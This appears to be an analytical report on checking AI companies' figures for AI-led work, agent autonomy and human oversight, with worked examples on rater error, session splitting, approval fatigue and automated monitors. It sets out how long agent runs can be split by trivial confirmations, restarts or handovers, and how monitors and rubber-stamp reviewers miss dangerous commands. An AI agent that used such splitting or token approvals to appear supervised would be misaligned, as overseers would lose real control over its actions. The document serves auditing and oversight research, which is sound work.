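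An invented example shows how much the rule matters. An agent writes 1,000 lines of code. An engineer deletes 400 of them, types 200 new ones and merges the resulting 800 into the company's shared codebase.

| Rule | Calculation | AI-written share |
|---|---|---|
| Code produced, including lines later deleted | 1,000 of 1,200 lines | 83% |
| Code that survives to the merge | 600 of 800 lines | 75% |
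| Submissions in which AI wrote anything | 1 of 1 submission | 100% |

Google's 50% refers to new code, while Anthropic's figure of over 80% refers to merged code. If the companies also attribute edits, deletions and pasted text differently, that could explain some of the gap of at least 30 points.

The share of code written by AI can still help to check a company's other figures, because relabelling work from AL4 to AL3 does not change who wrote the code. If that share rises under a fixed counting rule while the AI-led share falls, engineers may be directing the AI more closely, or the company may have changed the boundary between AL3 and AL4.

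### Rating a sample again

The most direct check is to have outsiders rate a sample of the same work without seeing the company's labels. They need the underlying records rather than the company's summaries, and at least two people should rate each task independently. The sample must include tasks that the company rated AL3. Outsiders who review only AL4 tasks can find some that belong at a lower level, but they will miss any delegated work that the company has labelled as collaboration.

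The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of tasks to which the company and the outsiders gave the same label. This can mislead when one label is rare, as AL4 was at Anthropic in February. If two raters each label ten of 1,000 tasks AL4, with no overlap, they can agree on 98% of the tasks and still disagree about every task that either rater considered AI-led.

Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that would arise by chance:

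kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the example, chance agreement is 98.02%, slightly higher than the observed agreement, so kappa is slightly below zero.

Kappa measures how often raters disagree, but a reader looking for relabelling also needs to know the direction of the disagreement. The table shows two invented checks of 1,000 tasks. In both, the company reports 26% of tasks at AL4, and the outsiders agree with it on 880 tasks.

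| Check | Both chose AL4 | Only company chose AL4 | Only outsiders chose AL4 | Neither chose AL4 | Kappa | Outsiders' AL4 share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced disagreement | 200 | 60 | 60 | 680 | 0.69 | 26% |
| One-sided disagreement | 240 | 20 | 100 | 640 | 0.72 | 34% |

The one-sided check has the higher kappa even though the company's figure is eight points below the outsiders'. A company could truthfully advertise "substantial agreement with independent raters" in either case. The full table of agreements and disagreements is much more informative and takes up hardly more space.

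### Correcting the reported share

If outsiders' ratings are accurate enough to treat as the truth, they can also be used to correct the reported figure. Epidemiologists have long used the same method to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The method requires the true-positive rate, which is the share of AI-led tasks that the company's rater labels AI-led, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of other tasks that the rater labels AI-led.

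The reported share consists of correctly labelled AI-led tasks plus wrongly labelled other tasks:

reported share = true share × true-positive rate + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

Solving this for the true share gives:

true share = (reported share − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

If the rater has a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%, a reported 26% corrects to (0.26 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 28%. Out of 1,000 tasks, AI led 280. The rater found 224 of these and wrongly added 36 of the other 720, so the errors nearly cancelled out and the total came to 260. With rates of 60% and 2%, the same 26% corrects to 41%, because the rater missed two in five AI-led tasks and added few by mistake.

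The correction has its own margin of error. If outsiders re-rated 400 randomly chosen tasks and found rates of 80% and 5%, the corrected 28% would have a 95% margin of about four points either way. With that margin, the check could not show that 26% was too low, but it could easily distinguish 26% from 41%.

Anthropic reported under 1% for February, which also limits how high its false-positive rate could have been. A rater with a false-positive rate of 5% would report about 5% even if AI led nothing, so Anthropic's rate must have been below 1% at that time, provided that it rated both months in the same way. If that rate still held in August, false positives could account for less than one of the 26 points, and any large error would have to be an understatement. But the rate may well have risen, because as AI takes on more of each task, more work comes close to the line between AL3 and AL4,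 where mistakes are most likely.

For this reason, outsiders should remeasure the error rates for each period. They should also say how far their own ratings can be treated as ground truth. Anthropic warns that Claude Code sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to be treated that way. Similarly, when METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, it found that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain. Where careful outsiders disagree, reporting two corrected shares, one based on a strict reading of AL4 and one on a generous reading, would be more honest than reporting a single number.

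### When a model rates its maker's work

In the R&D Automation Index, Claude models judge how much of the work Claude led. They may give Claude too much credit, for instance by accepting an agent's own account of what it accomplished, or too little. When Claude classified customers' tool calls, it sometimes found human involvement where there was none, and the same mistake would push research tasks from AL4 towards AL3. Only a comparison with other raters can show which tendency is stronger.

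The company also chooses which model rates the conversations, and that choice alone can change the result. For the September 2025 Economic Index, Appel and colleagues switched from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to the newer Claude Sonnet 4, then ran the older model on the new data as a check. Sonnet 4 classified 49% of the conversations as automation and Sonnet 3.7 classified 45%. The difference is as large as the fall in automation between August and November, a fall that Appel and colleagues later suggested might be due to new product features. Directive use rose significantly with either rater, but a company that switched raters without such a check could mistake the effect of the switch for a trend or present it as one.

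Some ratings are easy to check against records that do not depend on a model's judgement. In its study of Claude Code, Anthropic compared its classifier's labels with automatic logs and found code changes in more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code. This is good evidence that the classifier can recognise the kind of work done. However, no log records who "led" a task, so AL3 and AL4 ratings cannot be tested as directly. Anthropic also reports that its classifiers' labels matched those of a stronger reference model in the majority of sessions, but that is a low standard, and two models with similar training may make the same mistakes.

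A more convincing check would use a fixed set of tasks that people outside the company have rated. Before using a new rater model, the company would have to test it on these tasks and publish its error rates. A competitor's model could rate the same tasks as a further check, though it might have biases of its own.

Some evidence suggests that a company can understate its own automation. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* describes METR's review of a risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026. METR compared the report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". This finding concerns the speed of AI development rather than the labels on individual tasks, and it does not prove that Anthropic intended to mislead. METR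 could reach its conclusion only because it saw records that the public did not.

### A hiring law that let employers classify themselves

New York City's regulation of hiring software is a real-world analogy for what happens when organisations classify themselves. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" must have an independent auditor check it every year for racial and gender bias, publish a summary of the audit, and notify candidates.

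The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion. The city's rules narrow this to tools whose output is the only factor in the decision, outweighs every other factor or overrules conclusions that people have reached. An employer whose recruiters look at a candidate's score alongside a CV and an interview can decide that the score is just one factor among several. That judgement resembles the choice between AL4 and AL3, since both depend on how much a person contributed to a result that software largely produced.

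In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices to candidates from 13.

The study shows that the law produced little public information, but it cannot show why. An employer without a published audit may not use such a tool, or may have concluded in good faith that its tool falls outside the definition. It may also have chosen a convenient reading of the definition to avoid an audit, or ignored the law. The researchers could not tell these cases apart, so they could not count how many employers had broken the law or how many had done so deliberately. Nearly all the published audits put the tools above a common threshold for fair treatment of different groups. This is consistent with employers withholding unfavourable results, but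 employers with fairer tools may also have been more willing to publish.

The analogy is imperfect because outsiders couldn't see which employers had classified themselves out of Local Law 144, whereas work that an AI company rates AL3 still appears in its published totals. An outside rater can therefore check the AL3 work for tasks that should have been rated AL4. The company could make this easier by listing the tasks it considered for AL4 but rated AL3, with its reason for each.

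## Checking whether long runs have been split into short sessions

A company can make its agents look more closely supervised, without changing any labels, by recording one long stretch of unattended work as several short ones. Turn-length figures are especially easy to distort this way because a turn ends whenever the agent stops for any reason. Ordinary engineering decisions can also split runs, so this is worth checking even when a company acts in good faith.

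### How Anthropic timed its agent

Anthropic timed every turn in interactive use of Claude Code. The median was about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was similarly stable. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

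The figure rose smoothly across model releases. Anthropic argues that it would have jumped at each launch if better models alone had caused the rise. The company suggests that experienced users came to trust the agent more and gave it more ambitious tasks, while the product itself improved.

After mid-January the 99.9th percentile fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests that the doubling of the user base may have contributed, and that people returning from the holidays may have replaced hobby projects with more tightly defined work tasks. It thinks the most likely cause is a combination of these and other factors it has not identified. Latent Space, an AI newsletter, describes the same data as a dip followed by a rebound when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. If that is right, comparing early January with early February would have made a temporary dip look like a trend. A rebound tied to one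 model would also weaken the argument that releases made little difference.

Anthropic calls turn duration an imperfect proxy for autonomy. Faster models and parallel subagents shorten turns, more ambitious tasks lengthen them, and the company can measure only the net result. For example, Fast Mode generates Opus 4.6's output 2.5 times as fast, so a 50-minute turn spent entirely on generating text would take 20 minutes, with no more supervision than before.

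Measured run length also depends on whether idle time counts. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, a study by a company that sells software for measuring engineering teams, put the 99.9th percentile in Claude Code at 94 minutes, about twice Anthropic's figure. Jellyfish included idle time. One agent in its sample ran for over three hours while it waited for an automated build and test process, and another ran a scheduled check every ten minutes. The study also covered different users and a later period, so idle time may explain only part of the gap. Still, a company could raise its figure by counting the time its agents spend waiting.

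### Four ways to split a run

A run is all the agent work done on one task, and it can be recorded as several turns or sessions in at least four ways.

The simplest way to split a long run is to have the agent ask a trivial question. For example, the agent stops after ten minutes to ask whether it should continue. The user clicks "yes" without examining anything, and the log shows this token confirmation as the start of a new turn.

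Software can automatically restart an agent from its last saved state after it crashes or reaches a time limit, with no human involved. If each restart counts as a new turn, a two-hour run that restarts every 30 minutes appears as four half-hour turns.

An agent usually hands a task over to a new session because its model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long task has nearly filled the window, the agent can summarize its progress and pass the summary to a new session. The records may then show one run as two unrelated sessions.

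An agent can divide a task among several subagents, which often work at the same time. Four subagents working simultaneously for 30 minutes do two hours of work in half an hour. A company could record this as one turn of 30 minutes, four turns of 30 minutes or two hours of agent time. The half hour measures how long the work went on without a person, but the two hours is a better guide to how much work a person would have to check.

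All four have ordinary engineering uses, which usually leave traces that an auditor can look for.

| Split | Ordinary reason | Evidence for the ordinary reason | Evidence that points to gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial question | The agent needs a decision or permission | Users give different answers and the agent acts on them | Nearly every answer is "yes" and the questions come at fixed intervals |
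| Automatic restart | Crashes, maintenance or limits on cost | Error logs match the restarts | Restarts occur without faults, just before a reporting threshold |
| Handover | The context window is nearly full | Handovers occur at similar amounts of text | Handovers occur with most of the window empty |
| Subagents | Parts of the task can proceed at the same time | The subagents overlap and the task finishes sooner | The subagents work one after another and each counts as a separate run |

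None of the signs in the last column is conclusive. Engineers may start a fresh session early or run subagents in sequence because the agent works better with less text to keep track of. The date of a change and the reasons engineers recorded for it can help settle such cases. A ten-minute limit that a company introduced two years before anyone asked for the figure is much less suspicious than one introduced a month after a regulator set a threshold at 15 minutes.

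### When the model asks more questions

Questions are the hardest of the four to judge, because developers have good reasons to encourage them. Anthropic trains Claude to ask for clarification when a task is ambiguous and urges other developers to do the same. But training or prompting a model to ask more questions shortens its turns whether or not the questions matter. For example, two needless questions, evenly spaced, would split an hour of work into three 20-minute turns.

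Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons why Claude Code stopped, using a sample of 500,000 completed turns. The most common were:

| Reason for stopping | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer the user a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing passwords or other access | 12% |
| To get approval or confirmation before acting | 11% |

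Firms would find it hard to invent large numbers of stops for missing passwords, because an agent without a password often cannot continue. But they could easily add requests for confirmation, since a single line in the agent's standing instructions could make it ask for one every ten minutes. Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that product features may affect how often it stops.

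Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. If the longest turns come mainly from complex tasks, as they probably do, a small increase in how often the model asks could noticeably lower the 99.9th percentile without changing the median. A company could check for this by giving the old and new versions of a model the same tasks and publishing how many questions each asked.

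### What splitting does to the figures

Splitting long turns can greatly reduce a headline figure. Suppose a company's agent runs 1,000 turns, of which 998 last one minute and two last 120 minutes. When the turns are sorted by length, the 99.9th percentile is the 999th, which lasts 120 minutes. If the company then makes its agent pause every ten minutes for a one-click confirmation, each long turn becomes twelve ten-minute turns, for a total of 1,022. The 99.9th percentile is now the 1,021st turn, which lasts ten minutes.

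| Measure | Before the split | After the split | After the split, ignoring one-click confirmations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of turns or stretches | 1,000 | 1,022 | 1,000 |
| Median length | 1 minute | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| 99.9th percentile | 120 minutes | 10 minutes | 120 minutes |
| Total agent time | 1,238 minutes | 1,238 minutes | 1,238 minutes |
| Share of agent time in stretches of over an hour | 19% | 0% | 19% |

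The company has cut its headline figure by more than 90% with 22 clicks. The agent has done the same work, and 240 of its 1,238 minutes still passed in stretches of over an hour when nobody examined anything.

A better indicator would therefore measure agent time between substantive human inputs, meaning inputs that show the person examined the work or that change what the agent does. It would also weight the result by time instead of by turn. In the example, the two long turns are 0.2% of all turns but 19% of the agent's working time, and a reader who wants to know how much work goes unsupervised needs the 19% figure. Weighting by time is not enough by itself, because if one-click confirmations still count as breaks, splitting the long turns cuts the time-weighted share to zero, just as it cuts the percentile to ten minutes.

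Time-weighted measures are also steadier when the mix of users changes. If newcomers add 1,000 one-minute turns to the original 1,000 turns, the 99.9th percentile drops from 120 minutes to one minute, because it now falls on the 1,998th of 2,000 turns, just below the two long ones. The share of agent time in stretches of over an hour falls only from 19% to 11%, and the total time in those stretches stays at four hours. Publishing that total alongside the share would show readers that the long runs were still happening.

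With a single cut-off of one hour, a company could still lower its figure by arranging a proper review every 59 minutes. That might be a real improvement in supervision, but a smaller one than the fall in the figure would suggest. Reporting shares for several cut-offs, such as ten minutes, one hour and four hours, would show which run lengths the time had moved into. Companies should also report elapsed and active time separately, so that an agent waiting three hours for a test doesn't look the same as one working for three hours.

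Counting actions instead of minutes removes the effect of model speed, but splitting a run still lowers the figure. In its study of Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that each user prompt set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes over 100. If a confirmation counts as a prompt, adding eleven confirmation clicks to a run of 240 actions that began with one instruction lowers the average from 240 actions per prompt to 20. Thresholds based on sessions have the same weakness. GitKraken's *Agent Autonomy Score*, a measure in its developer tools, rates how often a developer runs sessions with ten or more tool calls. Splitting a session of 60 tool calls into ten sessions of six would leave none that meet the threshold.

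Splitting sessions can also make AI look more independent. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session among Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The average would have fallen by the same amount if staff had intervened as often as before but spread the work of every 11 sessions over 18. There is no evidence that this happened, and a real change is plausible because Claude's success rate on the hardest internal tasks doubled over the same period. Counting interventions per hour of agent time could rule out splitting as the explanation.

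### Joining sessions that belong to one task

A confirmation within a single session is fairly easy to find because the same log contains the work before and after it. But restarts, handovers and subagents may each create a new session with its own identifier. Jellyfish, for example, defines a session as one continuous process of the Claude Code program, so a restart begins a new one. SyFI, a University of Washington project, times each request from the user's message to the agent's final response before the next request, including waits for tools. It does this only within a session, so it does not add work that continues under a new identifier to the earlier time.

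Anthropic can link requests across sessions in Claude Code because it runs the product, but it has no reliable way to do so for customers who build their own agents on its API. An API request typically contains the instructions and history that the model needs to produce the next reply. The customer's software keeps track of which requests belong together, and the customer doesn't have to share that information with the provider. One customer may run thousands of agents at once under the same account. Requests are even harder to link after a handover, because a short summary may have little text in common with the conversation it replaces.

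The provider could compare the contents of requests to find those that belong together, but this would require analysing customers' private material. Anthropic calls for research across the industry on methods that protect privacy. For example, customers' software could attach the same random identifier to every request in a task, including those from subagents and restarted sessions. The provider could then add up the time without knowing what the task was. This would depend on customers' cooperation, and a customer who wanted to hide a long run could change the identifier halfway through.

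Without identifiers, the provider has to guess which sessions belong to the same task, for example by joining sessions from the same user when the gap between them is below some limit. The result depends on the limit it chooses. Consider a task done in three sessions of 40 minutes, with gaps of five and 20 minutes between them. A ten-minute limit joins the first two sessions and gives runs of 80 and 40 minutes of agent time, while a 30-minute limit gives a single run of 120 minutes. But the longer limit would also join three unrelated tasks if the same user ran them with the same gaps. Publishing the result under both limits would show how much the choice matters. The provider should also state what share of agent time it could not link to any task, since readers would otherwise mistake unlinked fragments for short runs.

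These difficulties are a much weaker excuse when a company reports on its own research. The company controls the software that starts the agents, so it can give each task an identifier and require every restart and subagent to keep that identifier.

### Ambulances that arrived in eight minutes

English ambulance services offer an analogy for what can happen to a measurement of time when managers' jobs depend on it. From 1996 the government wanted them to reach 75% of calls that might be immediately life-threatening ("category A") within eight minutes. In 2002 it made the target a central part of a public rating system, under which chief executives of failing services could lose their jobs. The number of services meeting the target rose from three out of 32 in 2000–01 to 26 out of 31 in 2004–05, according to *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and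 Hamblin, 2009).

Part of the improvement came from altered records. Inspectors from the Commission for Health Improvement, then the health service's inspectorate, found that one ambulance service had changed the recorded times of late responses to under eight minutes. They then checked the data for every service in England. *What's measured is what matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) explains that the number of responses should fall unevenly, but without a sudden break, as response times get longer. Some services instead had a spike at eight minutes and a shortage just after it. The inspectors found evidence of such "corrections" in about a third of services.

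For services with a clear break at eight minutes, the inspectors also tested whether the break could be due to chance. They fitted a regression to the numbers of calls with response times from 7:01 to 8:00 minutes and used it to predict how many calls should fall between 8:01 and 9:00. In most of the cases where they judged the break significant, the actual number lay outside the 95% prediction interval. One service had spikes at every full minute. Its staff had entered many of the times by hand, rounded to the nearest minute, so the inspectors attributed the spikes to poor record-keeping.

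The inspectors estimated that corrections had improved a service's reported performance by at most 6%. Reported performance had risen by up to 20% since 1999, so Bevan and Hamblin conclude that the target produced substantial improvements. They were more troubled by inconsistent definitions. Services classified anywhere from fewer than 10% to more than 50% of emergency calls as category A, and they started the clock at different points. Officially it started once staff had established the details of the call, which left room for interpretation.

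Starting the clock late is harder to detect than altering records. If a service starts timing every call a minute later than before, a response time of 8 minutes 50 seconds becomes 7 minutes 50 seconds, and every other response time also falls by a minute. The whole distribution shifts, so no spike appears at eight minutes.

A clearer rule did not solve the problem by itself. In 2005 a review moved the start of the clock to when a call reached the control room. In 2006, after whistle-blowers at one service raised concerns, an audit found that six of the 31 services had not recorded response times accurately. Some had started the clock late, some had not synchronised the control room's clocks with those of the ambulance crews, and some had changed a call's urgency afterwards to suit the response time.

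Outsiders could apply the inspectors' test to agents if companies published the full distribution of turn lengths instead of one or two percentiles. In the worked example, the split adds 24 turns of exactly ten minutes and leaves none longer. An ordinary time limit in the software could also produce such a spike, much as rounding did in the ambulance data, so a spike would be a reason to examine the records rather than proof of gaming. Pauses at irregular intervals would leave no spike, so an auditor would have to rejoin the runs and time them again to detect the splitting.

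According to Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service*, a national review later shortened the health service's target for the most urgent calls to seven minutes and changed the rules so that the clock stopped when the right vehicle arrived. The equivalent for an agent would be a clock that stops only when a person gives substantive input, not when they click "continue".

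## Checking whether counted human approvals are real oversight

It is hard to tell substantive human input from a token confirmation because both can leave the same entry in a log. Human oversight figures depend on this distinction even more than run lengths do. A company can raise its oversight figures by adding confirmation clicks to its product or by counting software as an overseer.

### Two shares with different meanings

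Anthropic reported in February 2026 that an estimated 73% of API tool calls had a human in the loop and that 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. The 73% is an upper bound because of the rater's mistakes. If Anthropic published the rater's error rates, readers could correct the 73% the same way they would correct a share of AI-led work.

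Anthropic's main text describes the 80% as the share of tool calls with any safeguard, including restricted permissions, which need no person. A footnote instead calls it an upper bound on tool calls with "direct human oversight". The post does not reconcile the two descriptions and leaves the precise definitions to a separate appendix. The main text's description is more plausible, because direct oversight requires a human in the loop, and only 73% of tool calls appeared to have one. Readers should therefore cite the 80% only as the share with some safeguard.

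Taken at face value, the two shares imply that between 53% and 73% of tool calls had both a safeguard and a human, at least 7% had a safeguard but no human, and up to 20% had neither.

Neither share shows whether the safeguards covered the actions that needed them most. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of actions, such as sending an email to a customer, were irreversible, so an overall share of 80% could include all of the irreversible actions or none of them.

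### How the share depends on the overseer

Anthropic's figures for its own research and engineering agents in August 2026 show that the amount of oversight a firm can report depends heavily on whether automated checks count. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were running at once on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before the agent took it. A second automated system examined transcripts, the records of what agents had done, and flagged some for further automated review. Only the highest-priority cases reached a person. Business Today gives the share of transcripts that the second system flagged.

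| Overseer | Unit | Reported figure |
|---|---|---|
| Automated monitor, before the action | Actions | 100% checked |
| The same monitor | Decisions | About one in 47,000 blocked |
| Automated system, after the action | Transcripts | About 100,000 a week flagged, or one to two per 1,000 |
| People | Highest-priority cases | About 50 a week |

Anthropic could truthfully describe these agents as 100% monitored even though its monitoring staff see almost nothing the agents do.

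Decisions and transcripts are different units, since one transcript can contain many decisions. Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions in August, so the first monitor blocked roughly 21,000 or more of them. The flagging rate implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. If each case that reached a person was a single transcript, people saw about one in every one to two million transcripts.

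Combining the two sets of figures gives about two to five decisions per transcript, which is surprisingly few for agents that work through long tasks. The two systems may cover different agents, or a transcript may record only part of a run. Readers could settle this if Anthropic published the number of decisions and transcripts that each system covered.

Anthropic's engineers also direct agents and review their code, so the 50 cases a week are only part of its human oversight. A low blocking rate does not show that the agents behaved well, because a monitor that missed most dangerous actions would also block few.

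### Why approvals become clicks

People cannot carefully approve every action at this scale. Spending ten seconds on each of a billion actions would take 2.8 million hours, or a month's work for about 17,000 full-time reviewers. A company that requires human approval for every action will therefore get approvals from people who have not had time to review them.

Habit has a similar effect on individual users. Claude Code originally asked for permission before it ran commands or changed files, unless the user had changed the settings. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gave a figure of 97%. In addition, 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the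 prompts.

A high approval rate does not prove inattention. If 97% of the commands are harmless and useful, a perfect reviewer will approve 97% of them. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude submits for approval and only 3% of its permission requests. They may reject more plans both because a plan gives them more to disagree about and because they read plans more carefully.

Faults are also rare, which makes them harder to spot even for people who are trying. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent pictures of objects, much like an X-rayed suitcase. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. When tools were rare, people also decided much more quickly that an image contained none, which suggests that they had become used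 to giving up early. In some later experiments the effect disappeared when people could correct their last answer, but it persisted in others that used realistic images of luggage.

Detection can fall much further when targets are even rarer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

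Dangerous actions by agents may be much rarer than that. If one decision in 47,000 is a rough guide, a person who checked a decision every ten seconds would work for about 130 hours before reaching one that needed blocking. Judging a command is a different skill from finding a shape in a picture, so these experiments are only an analogy, and their percentages do not apply to agent approvals.

### A test of people approving an agent's commands

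Anthropic's August post includes a more direct test. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work with Claude Code in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

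The testers blocked 143 of 1,053 commands (13.6%, with a 95% interval of about 12% to 16%). Auto mode, in which an AI classifier decides whether to allow each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often one blocked a command that the other allowed, and subtraction gives the remaining cells of the table.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
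| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the testers and the classifier to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. Human approval would therefore have added about half a percentage point. Yet a company that counted only human approvals would have reported full oversight with the testers alone and none with the classifier alone.

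Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, as one would expect from fatigue. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who clicked fastest may have been the most likely to reach 50 prompts.

The study supported a product decision Anthropic announced in the same post, so independent replication would be valuable. People may take more care with their own code than with a test environment, although knowing they were being evaluated should have made the testers more alert. The result is good evidence that approvals can fail badly, but weaker evidence of how often they fail in ordinary work.

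The classifier's 89% may not carry over to ordinary work either. In the test described in Anthropic's earlier post, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted (95% interval roughly 9% to 30%). In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented, sometimes because the user had approved something similar before. A token confirmation can therefore also weaken later automated checks. Anthropic advised against using auto mode to replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

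### How the law separates token from meaningful involvement

Courts and regulators faced this problem before AI agents existed, because some rules apply only when no human takes part in a decision. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company might try to avoid the rule by having an employee click "confirm" on every decision.

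Under guidelines that European data-protection authorities finalised in 2018, a decision is still solely automated if an employee routinely applies the software's output without any real influence on the result. Oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". It must come from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

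The Amsterdam Court of Appeal drew the same distinction in April 2023, in a case that drivers brought after Uber deactivated their accounts over alleged fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed what the software flagged, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court found that Uber had not shown the human role to be much more than symbolic, partly because the company had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge its reviewers had.

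The United Kingdom has since put this distinction into law. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The Information Commissioner's Office, the country's data-protection regulator, had already said in its AI guidance that reviewers should weigh up and interpret the software's recommendation and be able to go against it. Under that guidance, if reviewers routinely agree with the software and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated.

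Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, see a clear risk that people who formally make the final decision will come to rubber-stamp the AI's suggestions. They say regulated firms are responsible for preventing this through staff training and organisational processes. They also cite a review for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority that warns of a gap where responsible individuals cannot exercise "meaningful human control". But they doubt that better reviewers will be enough, because people may be unable to foresee what an autonomous system will do.

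These laws apply only by analogy to most of what agents do, since editing a file rarely has a legal effect on anyone. But an auditor can ask the same questions about an approval figure: whether the reviewer could see the relevant material, understood it, had the power to refuse and ever changed the result.

### 1.2 seconds per claim

A recorded human review can take little more than a second. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, after software had flagged a mismatch between the diagnosis and the treatment. According to internal documents, the doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case. An adult reading at a typical speed of 240 words a minute would get through about five words in that time.

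Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said it created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings. If a case depended only on whether two codes matched, a doctor may have had little to read, but the doctor's approval would also have added little to the software's check.

### Four tests of an approval figure

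The Cigna case suggests comparing the time a reviewer spent on a request with the time needed to read it. Suppose an agent asks for approval of a code change that runs to 1,200 words with its explanation. Reading it takes five minutes at 240 words a minute, so a reviewer who approves after eight seconds cannot have read it. Eight seconds may be enough for a request to run a familiar set of tests. An average review time would mix these two kinds of request, so companies should report the share of approvals that came too quickly for anyone to have read the material. A longer review time doesn't prove that the reviewer paid attention, because a reviewer may leave a request open over lunch and a company could disable the "approve" button for five minutes.

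How often reviewers change or refuse requests shows whether they affect the outcome. A rate near zero is ambiguous, since it could also mean that the agents seldom make mistakes. Comparing rates across kinds of request is more informative. Reviewers who refuse 20% of requests to delete data and 1% of requests to read a file are probably exercising judgement, whereas reviewers who refuse 3% of both may not be. If a company set a target for refusals, reviewers could meet it by refusing harmless requests, so an auditor should read a sample of refusals to find out what each one changed.

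The reviewer's authority is harder to measure, but an auditor can check whether some of the reviewer's refusals held. A manager may have overruled the reviewer, or the agent may have achieved the same result another way. Workload also limits authority in practice. A reviewer who has to clear 400 requests in an eight-hour shift has an average of 72 seconds for each.

A seeded test measures how many faults reviewers stop. Suppose a company's reviewers have approved every real action on record, and the company reports that humans oversee 100% of its agents' actions. An auditor places 200 dangerous-looking but harmless requests among the real ones, and the reviewers stop 46 of them, or 23% (95% interval about 18% to 29%). The reviewers are doing some checking, since they would have stopped none if they never looked. But if agents make 100 similar mistakes in a million actions, about 77 will go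 ahead with a human approval on record.

Seeding fewer faults makes the estimate less precise. Had the auditor used only 20 and the reviewers stopped five, the result would have been 25%, with an interval of about 11% to 47%. The company also has to report how often its reviewers refuse sound requests, because reviewers who refused 23% of all requests at random would also stop about 46 of the 200 faults. In this example the reviewers refused no real requests, so random refusal is not a plausible explanation for the faults they stopped.

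Seeded tests can make reviewers look better than they are. If the 200 faults are spread among 20,000 requests, one request in 100 is faulty, which may be hundreds of times the usual rate. The experiments on rare targets suggest that reviewers would catch a smaller share of faults in normal work. A company could also choose obvious faults or warn its reviewers in advance. Planting only a few faults at a time over a long period, and having an outsider choose them, would reduce these problems.

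When an agent's actions pass through several filters before reaching a human reviewer, the test has to follow each fault through all of them. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* criticises Anthropic for reporting how often its monitors flag simulated attacks but not how often those attacks reach human review, since later filters can discard them. For example, if the first monitor flags 90% of attacks, later filters pass on half of those, and reviewers recognise 80% of the attacks they see, then reviewers recognise only 36% of all the attacks.

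### When fewer approvals do not mean less oversight

Anthropic argues against judging oversight by the number of approvals. In its February study, Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this rose to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each action in advance to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. It therefore advises governments not to require approval of every action, which would create friction without necessarily making agents safer.

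Anthropic's later test supports part of this argument, because paid testers approving commands stopped few of the dangerous ones. It did not test whether people who watch and interrupt would have stopped more.

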